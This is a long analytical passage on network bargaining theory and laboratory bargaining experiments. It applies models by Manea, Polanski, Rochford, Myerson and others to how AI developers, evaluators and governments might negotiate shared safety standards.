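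Manea's general rule compares groups of parties that make no deals among themselves. A group's shortage ratio is the number of partners its members have between them, divided by the number of members. The group with the lowest ratio, if it is below 1, gets the worst terms in the network, and the ratio of a member's share to its partner's share in each deal equals the shortage ratio. On the line, A and C have one partner between them, so the ratio is 1 to 2 and each gets a third of any deal it makes. If three parties shared a single partner, each would get a quarter.

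Having many contacts can add very little bargaining power under this rule. Manea describes a network with four sellers and nine buyers. One buyer can trade with all four sellers, and each seller also has two buyers who can trade with nobody else. With nine buyers for four sellers, the split is 9 to 4, so each seller gets about 69 and each buyer about 31. The buyer with four contacts gets the same share as the buyers with only one.

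Suppose the sellers are four AI developers and the buyers are outside evaluators who need access to their models. One evaluator has a working relationship with all four developers. Each developer also has two other evaluators who depend on it entirely, so none of the four has to offer the first evaluator good terms, even though that evaluator has alternatives.

The same rule shows how a quarrel between two parties can help a third. In another of Manea's examples, recast in these terms, one developer works with three evaluators and a second developer works with two of those three. The developers get 60 from each deal and the evaluators get 40. Then the second developer breaks with one of its two evaluators. It now depends on the other, and they split their deals 50–50, so that evaluator gains even though its own contacts have not changed. The first developer also gains. The other two evaluators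 can now work only with it, so it gets 67 from each deal with them.

One reason to doubt the 67 for B on the line is that meetings happen at random, so B's second link gives it twice as many turns to make an offer. *Price Dispersion in Stationary Networked Markets* (Talamàs, 2019) keeps the newcomers but gives every party the same chance of proposing and lets the proposer choose whom to approach. A party's terms then depend only on its best partner, not on how many contacts it has. If all deals are worth about the same, very patient parties on the line split each one 50–50.

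In Talamàs's model, B's second contact matters if it is the better one. Suppose B is selling something that costs it nothing to provide and is worth 100 to A and 80 to C. B can get about 50 from A, so it will not accept less from C, and C keeps only 30. If B could reach only C, it would get 40. Talamàs's rules seem closer to how developers and regulators behave, since large organisations rarely leave to chance whom they negotiate with. If so, the two-thirds share in Manea's model is too high for a party whose contacts are all much alike.

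Both versions suit recurring contracts, such as those between developers and evaluators, because each new model needs evaluating and an evaluator that loses one contract can compete for the next. They suit a treaty badly because no new state replaces one that has signed.

### When each party can make only one deal

Sociologists and economists use exchange networks to study cases in which each party can close at most one deal. Any two linked parties can still produce 100, but a party that makes a deal becomes unavailable to others and is not replaced. This resembles the choice between two rival standards, where A and C might each promote their own and B is a government that can adopt only one.

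Polanski (2007), in *Bilateral bargaining in networks*, sets out a procedure for such a network. In every round, as many pairs as possible bargain at once. Pairs that agree leave the network for good, and the others stay for another round. The game ends when no remaining party has a partner. On the line A–B–C, only one pair can bargain at a time, and if it agrees, the third party has no partner left.

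When the parties are very patient, B gets almost all of the 100. The result is the same if we assume no particular bargaining procedure and just look for divisions that would last. Suppose A and B have agreed on a split that gives B 90. C gets nothing, so it would gladly offer B 95. A would then have to offer more, and the bidding would stop only when B had everything. Economists call an outcome stable if no two linked parties could both do better by making a deal with each other. Here the only stable payoffs are 0 for A, 100 for B and 0 for C, whether B makes the deal with A or with C.

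B's threat to walk out would not be enough by itself to get B the full 100. If A and B broke off contact permanently, B could bargain only with C and could expect half of the 100. B's outside option is therefore 50 and A's is 0, so an equal split of the remaining 50 gives B 75 and A 25. Rong and Tang (2026) use this case in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* to show that such threats do not lead to a stable outcome. Competition from C, which would otherwise be left with nothing, raises B's share from 75 to 100.

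A and C could avoid this by agreeing to share whatever one of them obtained from B. They could then bargain as a single party and expect 50 between them. But on this line they have no direct contact, so they have no way to reach such an agreement. This helps B even though B carries no messages at all.

The limit of one deal matters just as much. If B could adopt both standards, it would negotiate separately with A and C and could expect 50 from each. B's total would still be 100, but A and C would each get 50 instead of nothing. So A and C have more reason than B to make their standards compatible. Whether B could adopt both depends largely on whether one testing procedure can satisfy both sets of requirements, which is partly a technical question.

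B's position is also fragile. Suppose C finds another possible partner, a government D, so that the line becomes A–B–C–D. A can now make a deal with B while C makes one with D, so all four governments can have a deal. Stability then no longer determines the terms, because it is consistent with A getting anything from 0 to 100.

Rochford's *Symmetrically pairwise-bargained allocations in an assignment market* (1984) proposed a way to choose among the stable outcomes. Sociologists later arrived at the same idea and called the results balanced outcomes. Each pair applies the Nash bargaining solution, in which a party's outside option is the most it could get by luring another contact away from that contact's current deal, assuming that everyone else's payoffs stay the same.

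On the four-party line, A's outside option is 0, because it has no contact other than B. B could lure C away by matching what C gets from D. Let x be what B and C each get from their own partners. B would have to leave C with x and could keep 100 − x, so this is B's outside option. The pair then divides what remains of the 100 equally, which gives B

x = (100 − x) + x/2.

The solution is x = 67. B can get 33 elsewhere, and adding half of the remaining 67 brings its share to 67. A gets the other 33. The same reasoning gives C 67 and D 33.

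The parties can also reach these numbers by repeated adjustment. Suppose both pairs begin with an equal split. B could then get 50 from C, so it renegotiates with A and obtains 75, and C does the same with D. Now that C gets 75, B could get only 25 by luring it away, so B's payoff drops to about 63. The next rounds give B 69 and 66, and its payoff approaches 67. Rochford describes a rebargaining process of this kind. Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues (2009), in *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks*, show that simple adjustments between linked parties lead to balanced outcomes, so no central planner has to calculate them. They credit Kleinberg and Tardos with bringing the idea into computer science and with an efficient method for finding all the balanced outcomes of a network.

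A has gone from 0 to 33 without gaining any contacts. Its rival C acquired an alternative to B, so B can no longer play A and C against each other as effectively. A developer that depends on one government may therefore benefit when that government's other potential partner gains an alternative.

Rong and Tang doubt that B could get 67. B's claim rests on the 33 it says it could get from C. But if B and A broke up, that would leave a line of three, B–C–D, with C in the middle. C would then take everything and B would get nothing, so A should not believe the threat. Without the threat, both outside options are 0 and every party gets 50. Manea's shortage ratio gives the same equal split, and Polanski's procedure can also lead to it.

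Rubinstein's alternating-offers model supports the same conclusion, because an outside option matters in that model only if it is better than the current deal. When everyone has 50, B would have to leave C with at least 50, so B could keep no more than the 50 it already has.

Which answer is more plausible depends on how B looks for alternatives. The balanced outcome fits a party that can quietly get an offer from C while its talks with A continue and C's arrangement with D stays in place. Rong and Tang's equal split fits a public and final break, after which everyone bargains again from the new situation. Governments and companies usually sound out other partners before they walk away from anyone, which is a reason to prefer the balanced outcome. But this means that whether the answer is 50 or 67 depends on diplomatic habits as well as on the network.

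If A and D also open a link, so that the four form a ring, no one has a weak position any more, but even these refinements do not determine the terms. Any division, whether 50–50 or 80–20, is possible as long as A and C get the same amount and B and D get the rest, because each party could then get from its other contact exactly what it gets from its present partner.

### The four sets of rules compared

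The table gives the payoffs on the line A–B–C when the parties are very patient. In Calvó-Armengol's and Pelliccia's models, the payoffs are averages over which parties end up in the one deal. In Manea's model, each payoff is what a party gets when its turn to make a deal comes, so the payoffs add up to more than 100.

| Rules | Who proposes | After a refusal | When it ends | A, B, C | Closest real situation |
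|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvó-Armengol: direct contacts only | A random party, to a random contact | The party that refused makes the next offer | At the first deal | 25, 50, 25 | A first bilateral deal that others have to accept |
| Pelliccia: contact through others as well | A random party, to someone on a random route | The party that refused makes the next offer | At the first deal | 29, 42, 29 | A first deal where the go-between may take the place of one side |
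| Manea: newcomers replace those who agree | Either party on a random link | Both wait for another meeting | Never | 33, 67, 33 | Repeated contracts, such as those for evaluating models |
| Polanski: one deal each, nobody replaced | One party in each chosen pair | Both stay for the next round | When no possible pair remains | 0, 100, 0 | Joining one of two rival standards |

B is never worse off than A or C. How much better off it is depends mainly on what happens to the party it passes over. Under Polanski's rules, that party loses its only chance of a deal, so it will accept almost anything. Under Manea's rules, it can wait for the next B, which limits what B can demand. In the other two models, the party passed over also ends up with nothing, but B cannot make A and C bid against each other because whoever refuses an offer gets to make the next one. A party in the middle therefore gains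 from being able to make its choice final and from having both potential partners know this.

### Two-party deals and standards that bind many

In all four models, each deal divides a gain between two parties and does not apply to anyone else, so different pairs can split the money differently. This limits how well the models fit a shared safety standard, which has to be the same for all the parties it binds. If A and B settle on a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, B cannot then offer C a 15-day deadline and still have a common standard.

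Leaving somebody out is also less attractive when the parties are negotiating a shared standard. In an exchange network, B can get everything because it needs only one of the other two. In the running example, if B played the two developers against each other and signed with only one, it would give up most of what the standard is worth. C knows this, so B's threat to leave it out is weak. The result in which B gets 100 is therefore a poor guide to talks about a standard meant to include everybody, though it is a reasonable guide to a contest between rival standards.

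*Symmetrically multilateral-bargained allocations in multi-sided assignment markets* generalises Rochford's solution for pairwise bargaining to deals that need one party from each of several sides. For example, a developer, an evaluator and a regulator could make such a deal, and each could threaten to join its best alternative group. But every party still belongs to only one group, and the groups do not have to agree with each other on anything.

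Lee (2014), in *Multilateral Bargaining in Networks*, comes closer to a general agreement. The parties can talk only to their neighbours, but one party can pay a neighbour upfront and take over its communication links, so a coalition can grow one purchase at a time. If every party is linked to every other, or the parties form a ring, there is an equilibrium in which they all try to agree as soon as possible. In other networks, Lee finds that deliberate delay is common. The result for those two networks does not cover a line like A–B–C, where the two ends cannot talk directly. Lee's solution also requires parties to sell their place in the talks, which a regulator can hardly do.

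## What experiments show when some people cannot talk to each other

The models differ on what a party in the middle can expect, partly because they make different assumptions about how people react to offers and refusals. Researchers can study those reactions in a laboratory by setting the payoffs and links, changing one link or one rule about talking, and seeing who earns more. Most participants are students dividing small sums of money.

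### What a central position earns

In *Bargaining and Network Structure*, Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette (2005) tested networks in which each person could close only one deal. The 105 participants, mostly economics and business students in Barcelona, took part in 15 sessions of seven people. Each session began with two separate groups. One was the line A–B–C, with B as a buyer and A and C as rival sellers, and the other had two buyers and two sellers.

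In each of ten periods, the sellers proposed ways to divide 2,500 units with a buyer. If a buyer refused, the buyers made the next offers and the amount shrank by 100. Anyone left without a deal got 200. Everyone could see all the offers, and people changed positions between periods. Participants earned about $11 on average.

In theory, competition between A and C gives B 2,300 (92%). In the first four periods, B got about 59%. In sessions where no later change should have affected B, B's share kept rising and averaged 77% to 79% over the last six periods. Competition between A and C therefore works roughly as Polanski's model assumes, but people need practice before they bid away most of what they could earn. Two developers competing for the same government may negotiate only once, in which case the early periods are the better guide.

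People were also less likely to accept a given offer the more their predecessors in the same position had received. Similarly, a first agreement between a developer and an evaluator might become the standard by which others judge their own agreements.

In eight of the sessions, the second group was a line of four people, like the line A–B–C–D on which Rochford's balanced outcome and Rong and Tang's equal split disagree. With the payoffs used here, the balanced outcome would give 1,600 to each person in the middle and 900 to each person at the ends. Before the researchers joined the groups, the people in the middle earned about 1,290 on average and those at the ends about 1,110, which is much closer to an equal split. The remaining gap disappeared when all four people had two links, and Charness and colleagues suggest that having only one contact makes people nervous and less aggressive.

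After the fourth period, the researchers added a link between the two groups. In some sessions, it connected B to a seller in the other group. B already had two sellers competing for its business, so in theory the link should change nothing, and the division in the other group stayed roughly equal. In the remaining sessions, the link connected one of B's two sellers to a buyer in the other group. All seven people then belonged to a single market with four sellers and three buyers, so one seller had to end up without a deal. In theory, the resulting competition should spread along the links until every buyer gets 2,300.

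The two buyers in the other group did gain. Their average earnings rose from 1,120–1,290 to 1,370–1,540, and the sellers they dealt with lost several hundred units each. These changes affected even a buyer and a seller who were not on the new link, but they were far smaller than predicted. B's other seller, who had no new contact, also earned more than before, so a rival's new alternative can help a party even where theory predicts no effect.

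*Communication Networks in Markets* (Gallo, 2020) models buyers and sellers who learn about past deals from their contacts. In the model, everyone in a group gets the same terms, which depend on the group's least connected members. Gallo predicted that groups do better when they have many links or when the links are spread evenly, and an experiment that compared four networks, using groups of six, supported this. If evaluators told each other what access they had obtained from developers, the group would therefore gain most by including its most isolated members.

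In an exchange network, a party can always deal with one partner and leave another out. *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) examined how much this matters by letting three players negotiate freely over coalitions and shares. Greater bargaining power raised a player's payoff only if that player could credibly threaten to exclude someone by forming a smaller coalition. Even then, the payoffs were more equal than theory predicted. In the running example, B's threat to sign with only one developer is weak, so the 50 that the Myerson value gives B may be too high, and real negotiators might end up closer to 40 each.

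### Who gains from controlling the conversation

*How communication links influence coalition bargaining* (Bolton, Chatterjee and McGinn, 2003) reports an experiment that varied who could talk to whom in a three-person negotiation, whereas a missing link in an exchange network means that two people cannot trade. Any two people could make a deal without the third, and some coalitions had more to divide than others. According to *Communication in multilateral bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2014), participants in that experiment chose among preset divisions, and nobody had the formal role of proposer.

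Restricting communication strongly affected the outcomes, though not always as theory predicted. According to the summary in *The Timing of Communication and Retaliation in Bargaining* (Baranski and Haas, 2022), people at the centre of the conversation were more likely to be in the winning coalition but earned only slightly more than others. This resembles Calvó-Armengol's model, in which B takes part in more deals but doesn't get better terms. Similarly, a government through which two developers communicate might be almost certain to be part of the agreement but have little say over its terms.

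Bolton and colleagues conclude that people with weak alternatives would benefit from restricted communication, especially if messages pass through them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A and B can produce 100 together, A and C can produce 80, and B and C only 10. If all three bargain in the open, C would offer A up to 80 to avoid being left out, so B has to leave A at least 80, and C ends up with nothing. Now suppose A and B can communicate only through C. C has no reason to pass on B's offers, so A can only make a deal with C. If they split their 80 equally, C gets 40 instead of nothing, although the total falls by 20.

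People with strong alternatives have the opposite interest. Bolton and colleagues expect them to do well when talks are public, because public talks encourage competitive bidding. In the example, A benefits if B can see what C is offering. But participants tended to make their offers privately, which Bolton and colleagues consider one of the frictions behind many of their results. If C's offer is private, A can tell B that C has offered 80, but B cannot check this and may refuse to match it.

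For AI standards, this suggests that a state with many possible partners should want offers to be visible to everyone, while a state with few should try to host the talks or carry messages between the others. The experiment supports Britain's strategy of seeking a central role in international discussions as a way to be included in an agreement, but it gives less reason to expect that Britain would get a large share of the gains.

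### Private bids before a proposal

Private offers do not always protect the weaker side. Agranov and Tergiman had 235 UCLA undergraduates bargain in groups of five over 250 tokens, worth $5. One randomly chosen member proposed a division, which needed three of the five votes to pass. After a rejection, the amount shrank by a fifth and the computer again picked a proposer at random. The standard prediction is that the proposer keeps 170 tokens, gives 40 to each of two others and leaves the last two with nothing. Talk should make no difference, because promises are not binding.

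In practice, proposers kept much more when the group could communicate. Without communication, they kept 110 tokens on average in the last five of 15 sessions. When the group could exchange messages before the proposal, they kept 144. Extra practice without messages did not help, since proposers who played 30 sessions did no better than those who played 15.

In their messages, members told the proposer how little they would accept for their vote, and they usually raised the subject themselves. Almost 90% of these messages were private. The proposer needed only two of the other four votes, so each member had a reason to ask for less than the others. By the end, fewer than 5% of participants in any session were appealing for fairness. In a similar experiment by Baranski and Kagel, groups of three divided $30. Proposers kept $14.60 without communication and between $17.60 and $19 with it.

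This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that private offers soften competition. A likely explanation is that the voters here knew they were interchangeable, so they knew there was a rival bid without seeing it. In the three-person game with unequal coalitions, a bidder had more reason to wonder whether the rival offer was real. Companies that want the same seat on a drafting group may be more like the interchangeable voters. If so, whoever writes the draft would gain by hearing from each company separately.

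Baranski and Haas tested whether the timing of communication matters. Their 186 participants at New York University divided $30 in groups of three by majority vote. The predicted split was $20 for the proposer and $10 for one of the voters. Some groups could not communicate, some could send public and private messages before the proposal, and some could send them both before the proposal and before the vote.

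Proposers did best when communication stopped once they had made the proposal. When the two voters could still talk to each other, they could encourage each other to reject a greedy proposal, and the proposer's advantage shrank. Groups still reached agreement fastest under this rule. In Baranski and Kagel's experiment, voters who agreed to exclude the proposer from the next deal followed through only about a quarter of the time, but the possibility may be enough to make a proposer more careful. A standards body that lets its members consult each other after seeing a draft therefore weakens whoever wrote it.

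After a proposer's offer failed, participants also punished that proposer by giving them less in later rounds, and they did so more when they could communicate. Most bargaining models rule this out by assuming that people ignore offers from earlier rounds.

### Public talks and durable agreements

A safety standard usually stays in force until the parties to it replace it. Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2016), in *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, tested bargaining under a similar rule. In groups of three, 120 Columbia University students repeatedly divided 60 tokens, worth $3. In each period, a randomly chosen member proposed a division, which passed if at least two members supported it. Otherwise, the previous division applied again. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every period. Some groups could not communicate, some could send only public messages, and others only private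 ones.

| Outcome | No messages | Private only | Public only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member gets at least 10 tokens | 71% | 45% | 95% |
| Every member gets exactly 20 | 49% | 31% | 90% |
| Two members share most of the tokens | 27% | 51% | 4% |
| A division that included all three carries over unchanged | 68% | 69% | 93% |
| A division between two members carries over unchanged | 17% | 58% | 0% (7 cases) |

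Private messages let two members agree to exclude the third and keep to that agreement. When messages were public, anyone who suggested this had to do so in front of the third member. Groups that included all three members talked more about fairness. They seldom mentioned punishment, so fear of retaliation probably does not explain the equal splits.

Private communication did not increase the proposer's advantage here, unlike in the one-off games, and public communication almost eliminated it. A proposer who wants a deal to last needs partners who will support it again when somebody else makes the next proposal. Offering equal shares is a simple way to secure that support. Drafting a standard may therefore give a party less power if others can soon reopen the text.

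The three members in this experiment were in identical positions, so none had a better alternative to advertise. That may be why these results seem to conflict with the claim that public talks favour people with strong alternatives. Public communication probably strengthens the influence of whatever comparison is most obvious to the group. Among equals that is an equal split, but when one partner is much sought after it may be the competing offers.

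Talks that include everyone can also hurt the party in the middle. In an experiment by Moellers, Normann and Snyder, one supplier sold to two competing firms. The three could raise their joint profit, at their customers' expense, by limiting the quantity sold. When the supplier could chat privately with each firm, they got about halfway to the most profitable quantity. When all three could chat together, they reached it, but the two firms received all the gains. The party in the middle may therefore prefer separate private talks even when a joint meeting would produce a better agreement for the group.

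### Trust and agreements that include everyone

Two people who have reached a preliminary deal may do better by bringing in a third, but either could then desert the other for the newcomer. In Aumann and Myerson's example, two parties therefore share 60 although all three could share 72. In *The micro-dynamics of coalition formation*, Diermeier, Swaab and colleagues (2008) tested whether communication helps people commit to a preliminary deal. They found that restricting communication channels undermined trust and led groups to final agreements that gave up some of the available gains.

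Restricted communication may therefore give a weak party a larger share of a smaller total. Whether that party gains overall depends on how much trust the restriction destroys, and a party that controls the channel has little reason to care about others' losses.

Baron and colleagues cite the same study's observation that people with a preliminary deal seemed embarrassed to permanently exclude the third person. They also point out that its participants were not paid, so they lost no money by excluding someone or giving up part of the total. Bolton and Brosig-Koch (2012), in *How do coalitions get built*, found a similar benefit from communication in a different setting, where one person could form a coalition of two and then extend it to a third. Efficient coalitions were more common when people could talk, even though nothing they said was binding.

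Social contact may be part of the explanation. *Who Says What to Whom*, a paper based on two experiments, argues that earlier studies exaggerated how readily people exclude others because participants in those studies could hardly interact. If so, the lack of direct contact would be a drawback of using an intermediary between governments that refuse to meet, even if it relayed every message accurately.

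### From students to governments and companies

The direction of these effects is a better guide to real negotiations than their size. In the Barcelona experiment, Charness and colleagues rejected nine of their 11 predictions about exact payoffs, but nearly all their predictions about who would earn more than whom held up. The reasons for the direction of the effects, such as competition between replaceable partners, do not depend on the participants being students.

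The largest difference between these experiments and negotiations over AI safety standards is that the students are dividing money. They can split 60 tokens as 30, 30 and 0, but a common reporting deadline is the same for everyone it covers. A student outside the winning coalition also gets nothing and has to accept the result, whereas a developer outside a voluntary standard can carry on as before. Results about buying votes therefore apply better to standards bodies that decide by majority than to accords that need each party's consent.

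In most of these experiments, the money came from the researchers. Baranski and Haas report that group members competed less and asked for fair shares more often when they had produced the money together. The benefits of a shared safety standard also come from what its members do, so the fierce underbidding for votes at UCLA may understate how much a drafter would have to offer to win support.

Students also know exactly how much there is to divide, but a government may not know what a standard is worth to a rival, and the rival has reason to mislead it. In that case, the kind of messages that quickly revealed the lowest price people would accept in the laboratory would be less informative. Hiding what others have agreed may matter little, since one exchange-network study cited by Charness and colleagues found that this slowed people down without noticeably changing the outcome.

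Most of the participants were anonymous, and the researchers kept moving them into new groups, whereas states and large companies meet the same counterparts for decades. Participants retaliated against insulting offers within a few minutes, and retaliation should matter more between parties who remember each other. However, the small stakes could have made participants fairer than states or companies would be, because an equal split cost someone only a few dollars.

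Private talks also serve purposes for governments that they do not serve for students. Pruitt (2008) explains that secret back channels between adversaries give leaders political cover and let them talk to opponents they do not formally recognise, sometimes through a chain of intermediaries. But agreements that rely heavily on these channels can be flimsy because too few people support them. The two-person deals at Columbia were fairly durable when members could talk privately, but the excluded student could only wait for another chance to propose or to win over one of the other two. Excluded ministries, legislators and allies can do much more to wreck a deal between governments. Pruitt recommends spending enough time to assemble a broad central coalition.

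## When nothing can be paid across the table

Students who divide 60 tokens can move one from pile to pile, and one person gains exactly what the other gives up. The Myerson value requires benefits that can be transferred in the same way. Suppose the three-party standard in the running example brings A, B and C 40 each. B can only end up with 50 if A and C each hand over 5. If they can't, B must take its advantage in another form or go without it.

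### What transferable utility requires

Utility is transferable only if a gain keeps its full value when it changes hands. Cash nearly meets this condition between two companies of similar size, but less so between a rich party and a poor one, because a million dollars matters more to the poor one.

Many of the gains and losses from a safety standard aren't monetary. A government may gain security from knowing that a rival state tests its models for bioweapon risks, but it cannot transfer part of that security to a third country. A developer may lose three months of its lead over competitors, which no regulator can restore. A company that discloses an incident exposes itself to future lawsuits. Each party can perhaps put its own price on these gains and losses, but there is no common price, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own.

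Even where a payment would work, competitors may not be free to pay each other. Economists who study bilateral oligopoly, a market with a few large firms on each side, usually leave payments between firms on the same side out of their models. *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining* (Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee, 2014) explains that such payments would generally violate antitrust law, which also limits what rivals may discuss. In the paper's model, money moves only between a supplier and a customer, such as a hospital and an insurer. Each pair splits the value its own agreement adds, assuming that all the other pairs will agree too.

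Payments along the supply chain can fail for a different reason. In an example from Collard-Wexler and colleagues, a carmaker needs parts from three suppliers, and the car is worth 1 with all the parts and nothing if any is missing. Once two suppliers have signed, the third adds the full value of 1, so it can claim half. All three can make this argument, so the carmaker would pay 1.5 for a car worth 1. A government that tried to buy the signatures of three indispensable developers would have the same problem. Either there would be no deal or the parties would have to divide the gain by some other rule.

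### One strictness level for three parties

An example with invented numbers shows what the lack of payments does to the content of a standard. Three parties must choose one strictness level, s, which might stand for the amount of independent testing a model needs before release. Compared with no agreement, each party gains

a × s − s²/2,

where a measures how much it values strictness. The squared term is the cost, which grows faster as the standard gets stricter. A party's ideal is s = a, and beyond s = 2a it would rather have no agreement. Call the parties reluctant (a = 2), moderate (a = 6) and keen (a = 8). All three must sign, and otherwise everyone gets 0.

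If they can pay each other, they do best to choose the standard with the largest total gain and settle the rest in money. The total is

16s − 1.5s²,

which stops rising when 16 − 3s = 0, at s = 5.33. This is also the average of the three ideals. The total gain is about 42.7, although the reluctant party loses 3.6 before payments. The others gain 17.8 and 28.4, so they can easily compensate it. The Nash solution gives each party a third of the total, or 14.2. To get there, the moderate party pays the reluctant one 3.6 and the keen party pays it 14.2.

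Without payments, the reluctant party refuses anything above 4, where its gain falls to 0. Nobody wants less than 2. The talks are therefore about the range from 2 to 4, and the Nash solution is the level that maximises the product of the three gains:

(2s − s²/2) × (6s − s²/2) × (8s − s²/2).

The product peaks at about s = 2.85. At that point, a slightly stricter standard would reduce the reluctant party's gain by a percentage equal to the sum of the percentage increases in the other two parties' gains.

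| Standard | Reluctant | Moderate | Keen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2, the reluctant party's ideal | 2.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| s = 2.85, Nash solution without payments | 1.6 | 13.0 | 18.7 | 33.4 |
| s = 4, the most the reluctant party accepts | 0 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| s = 5.33, before payments | −3.6 | 17.8 | 28.4 | 42.7 |
| s = 5.33, after payments | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 42.7 |

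Under unanimity, then, the party that wants the agreement least controls its content. If the keen party's ideal rose from 8 to 12, the Nash standard without payments would rise only from 2.85 to 2.87. If the reluctant party's ideal rose from 2 to 3, the standard would rise to 4.09. With payments, raising any party's ideal by 1 raises the standard by 1/3. A government that wants a strict standard may therefore achieve more by making the most reluctant developer slightly less reluctant than by recruiting more enthusiasts.

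The reluctant party gets a text close to its ideal but gains only 1.6, when payments would have brought it 14.2. The keen party dislikes the weak text but gains 18.7 from it, which is more than the 14.2 it would keep after paying everyone an equal share. It may therefore do better to secure the weak standard first and then offer to pay for a stricter one than to negotiate payments from scratch. If the parties treat s = 2.85 as their new disagreement point and split the extra 9.3 equally, they end up with 4.7, 16.1 and 21.8, in order from the most reluctant to the keenest.

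The veto itself accounts for only a small part of the loss, since a standard of 4 would still bring a total of 40, 2.7 short of the maximum. The other 6.6 is lost because the reluctant party uses its veto to pull the text towards its own ideal. All of this depends on the others being unable to go ahead without that party.

### Meetings of more than two, and no money

Myerson drops side payments from his theory in his 1980 paper on conference structures. He describes each coalition by all the combinations of payoffs its members could reach together, rather than by a single number. He also replaces links with conferences, which are meetings of two or more parties. Some parties may be willing to talk only in a committee or at a convention, with many others present, and a network of two-party links cannot represent that. Fairness now means that holding a conference must benefit all its members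 equally.

The wider definition matters even when money is available. Suppose A and C in the running example will meet only at a summit that B also attends, and nobody holds separate talks. All three gain equally from the summit, so each gets 40. If B can also talk privately with A and with C, the payoffs return to 35, 50 and 35, the same as without the summit. An intermediary's advantage therefore comes from its separate talks. Larger conferences also make no difference if every pair can already meet.

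Most of the 1977 result still holds. There is exactly one fair rule, and it is the only one under which any two parties can hurt each other equally by withdrawing. A party's payoff is still an average over the groups it might join. But its contribution to each group now depends on the payoffs the rule gives in smaller groups, so payoffs must be calculated from the smallest group up. Groups no longer have a fixed total to divide, so the simple table of joint gains no longer applies.

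The equal-gains rule can also be wasteful when nobody can pay. In the strictness example, the reluctant party can never gain more than 2, so the rule sets s = 2. It counts a gain of only 2 for each of the others and treats their remaining gains of 8 and 12 as discarded, though real parties would keep them. The rule needs weights to give a sensible answer. If one unit for the reluctant party counts as much as about 8 for the moderate party and 11 for the keen one, the weighted rule selects s = 2.85, the same as the Nash solution. Other weights select other standards, so without a common currency the result depends mostly on weights that the theory does not supply.

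Myerson also discusses a game by Alvin Roth that tests whether equal gains are believable. With payoffs scaled up to whole numbers, parties 1 and 2 can get 6 each by themselves. Either can instead make a deal with party 3 in which it gets 3 and party 3 gets 9. All three together can only draw lots among these deals. Roth argued that 1 and 2 would simply take their 6 each, since neither can do better. Myerson's rule gives 5, 5 and 2. In its defence, if party 2 refused to meet party 3 while party 1 went on meeting both, party 2 would drop from 5 to 3, so neither 1 nor 2 wants to be the first to break off. This is convincing if each party decides alone whom to meet. But two developers who could promise each other to shut out a third would probably take the 6 each, as Roth argued.

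### Conflict over which efficient outcome to choose

In the strictness example without payments, every standard from 2 to 8 is efficient, meaning that any change would hurt at least one party. Economists call this set the Pareto frontier. Technical expertise can help parties who are stuck below 2, because everyone gains from moving up, but it doesn't determine where between 2 and 8 they should stop.

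*Global Communications and National Power* (1991), by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, centres on how power shapes coordination between states. Other scholars of international institutions had mostly studied how states overcome a lack of information and monitor each other's promises. Krasner objected that this approach obscures power by treating cooperation as a problem that a clever enough design can solve. In global communications, states generally knew that they would all lose without coordination. They fought over which coordinated outcome to adopt, and the more powerful states usually prevailed.

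Before the 1970s, allocating the radio spectrum caused little conflict because states mainly wanted to avoid interfering with each other's signals. The same was true of telecommunications before the 1980s. New technologies then gave some states new interests and new power, and those states reopened the rules. Existing institutions did little to stop them. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), by contrast, power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles. No common rules emerged, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

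A state that can act alone therefore has little reason to bargain. Krasner's cases also suggest that a quiet period of technical cooperation on AI testing would be weak evidence that the cooperation will last, because a new capability might end it by changing which states need each other.

Bodies in which private experts write the rules may work differently. The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) presents findings from the book *New Global Rulers*, which argues that influence in these bodies does not follow from a state's economic power and depends more on how well companies and other interested groups organise at home and feed their views into the international process. This claim and Krasner's can both be true, since most of the disputes he studied were between governments.

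Compromise is easy when states disagree only about how strict a standard should be, because every level in between is workable. *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen, 2009) studies issues where a compromise is worth very little. Countries often have domestic standards with different designs, and a blend may work worse than either. Suppose getting everything it wants is worth 1 to a state, but getting half is worth only 1/4. Two such states would each get 1/4 by splitting the difference, but 1/2 on average by tossing a coin for the whole. However, the loser of the toss would have a strong reason to go back on the deal.

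Urpelainen argues that states use arbitration as a kind of lottery for such disputes, and make it public so that a loser that refuses to comply damages its reputation. He cites a count of 451 arbitrations between states from 1789 to 1990, of which 225 had a clear winner and only 30 were clearly compromises. Governments might accept a tribunal's ruling on whose audit format to use, but they seem much less likely to accept one on a rule they consider vital to national security.

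They could also agree before each country builds its own system. Urpelainen's example is chemical testing in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, whose members agreed to accept each other's test data but not each other's procedures for notifying regulators of new chemicals. Urpelainen attributes the difference to how far national systems had already become incompatible and expensive to change. Methods for testing AI models are still changing quickly, so agreeing on a common method should require less compensation now than after every regulator has trained its staff in a different one. But California, New York and the EU have already chosen different reporting deadlines.

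### What could take the place of money

A substitute for money can work even if it is a poor one. In the strictness example, moving from s = 2.85 to s = 5.33 is worth 14.5 to the moderate and keen parties together, and the reluctant party needs 5.2 to be no worse off. The others could therefore offer something that loses almost two-thirds of its value in the transfer, and everyone could still be better off. The parties don't need transferable utility, only something they can divide, promise credibly and take back if the other side breaks its word.

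| Substitute | Can it be divided? | Is the promise credible? | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Yes, by product, customer or date | More so if courts can enforce it | Yes, at a cost to the giver's own users |
| Compute | Yes, down to hours on a chip | For the term of a contract, if export rules allow | Rented capacity yes, delivered chips no |
| Early model access | Yes, by model, depth and length of access | Weakly, if the developer alone decides | Yes, but not what the user has learned |
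| Legal protection | By type of claim, or by duration | Only if a legislature passes it and keeps it | Slowly, unless it expires |
| A concession on another issue | Only if the parties rank the issues differently | More so if both parts take effect together | Depends on the issue |

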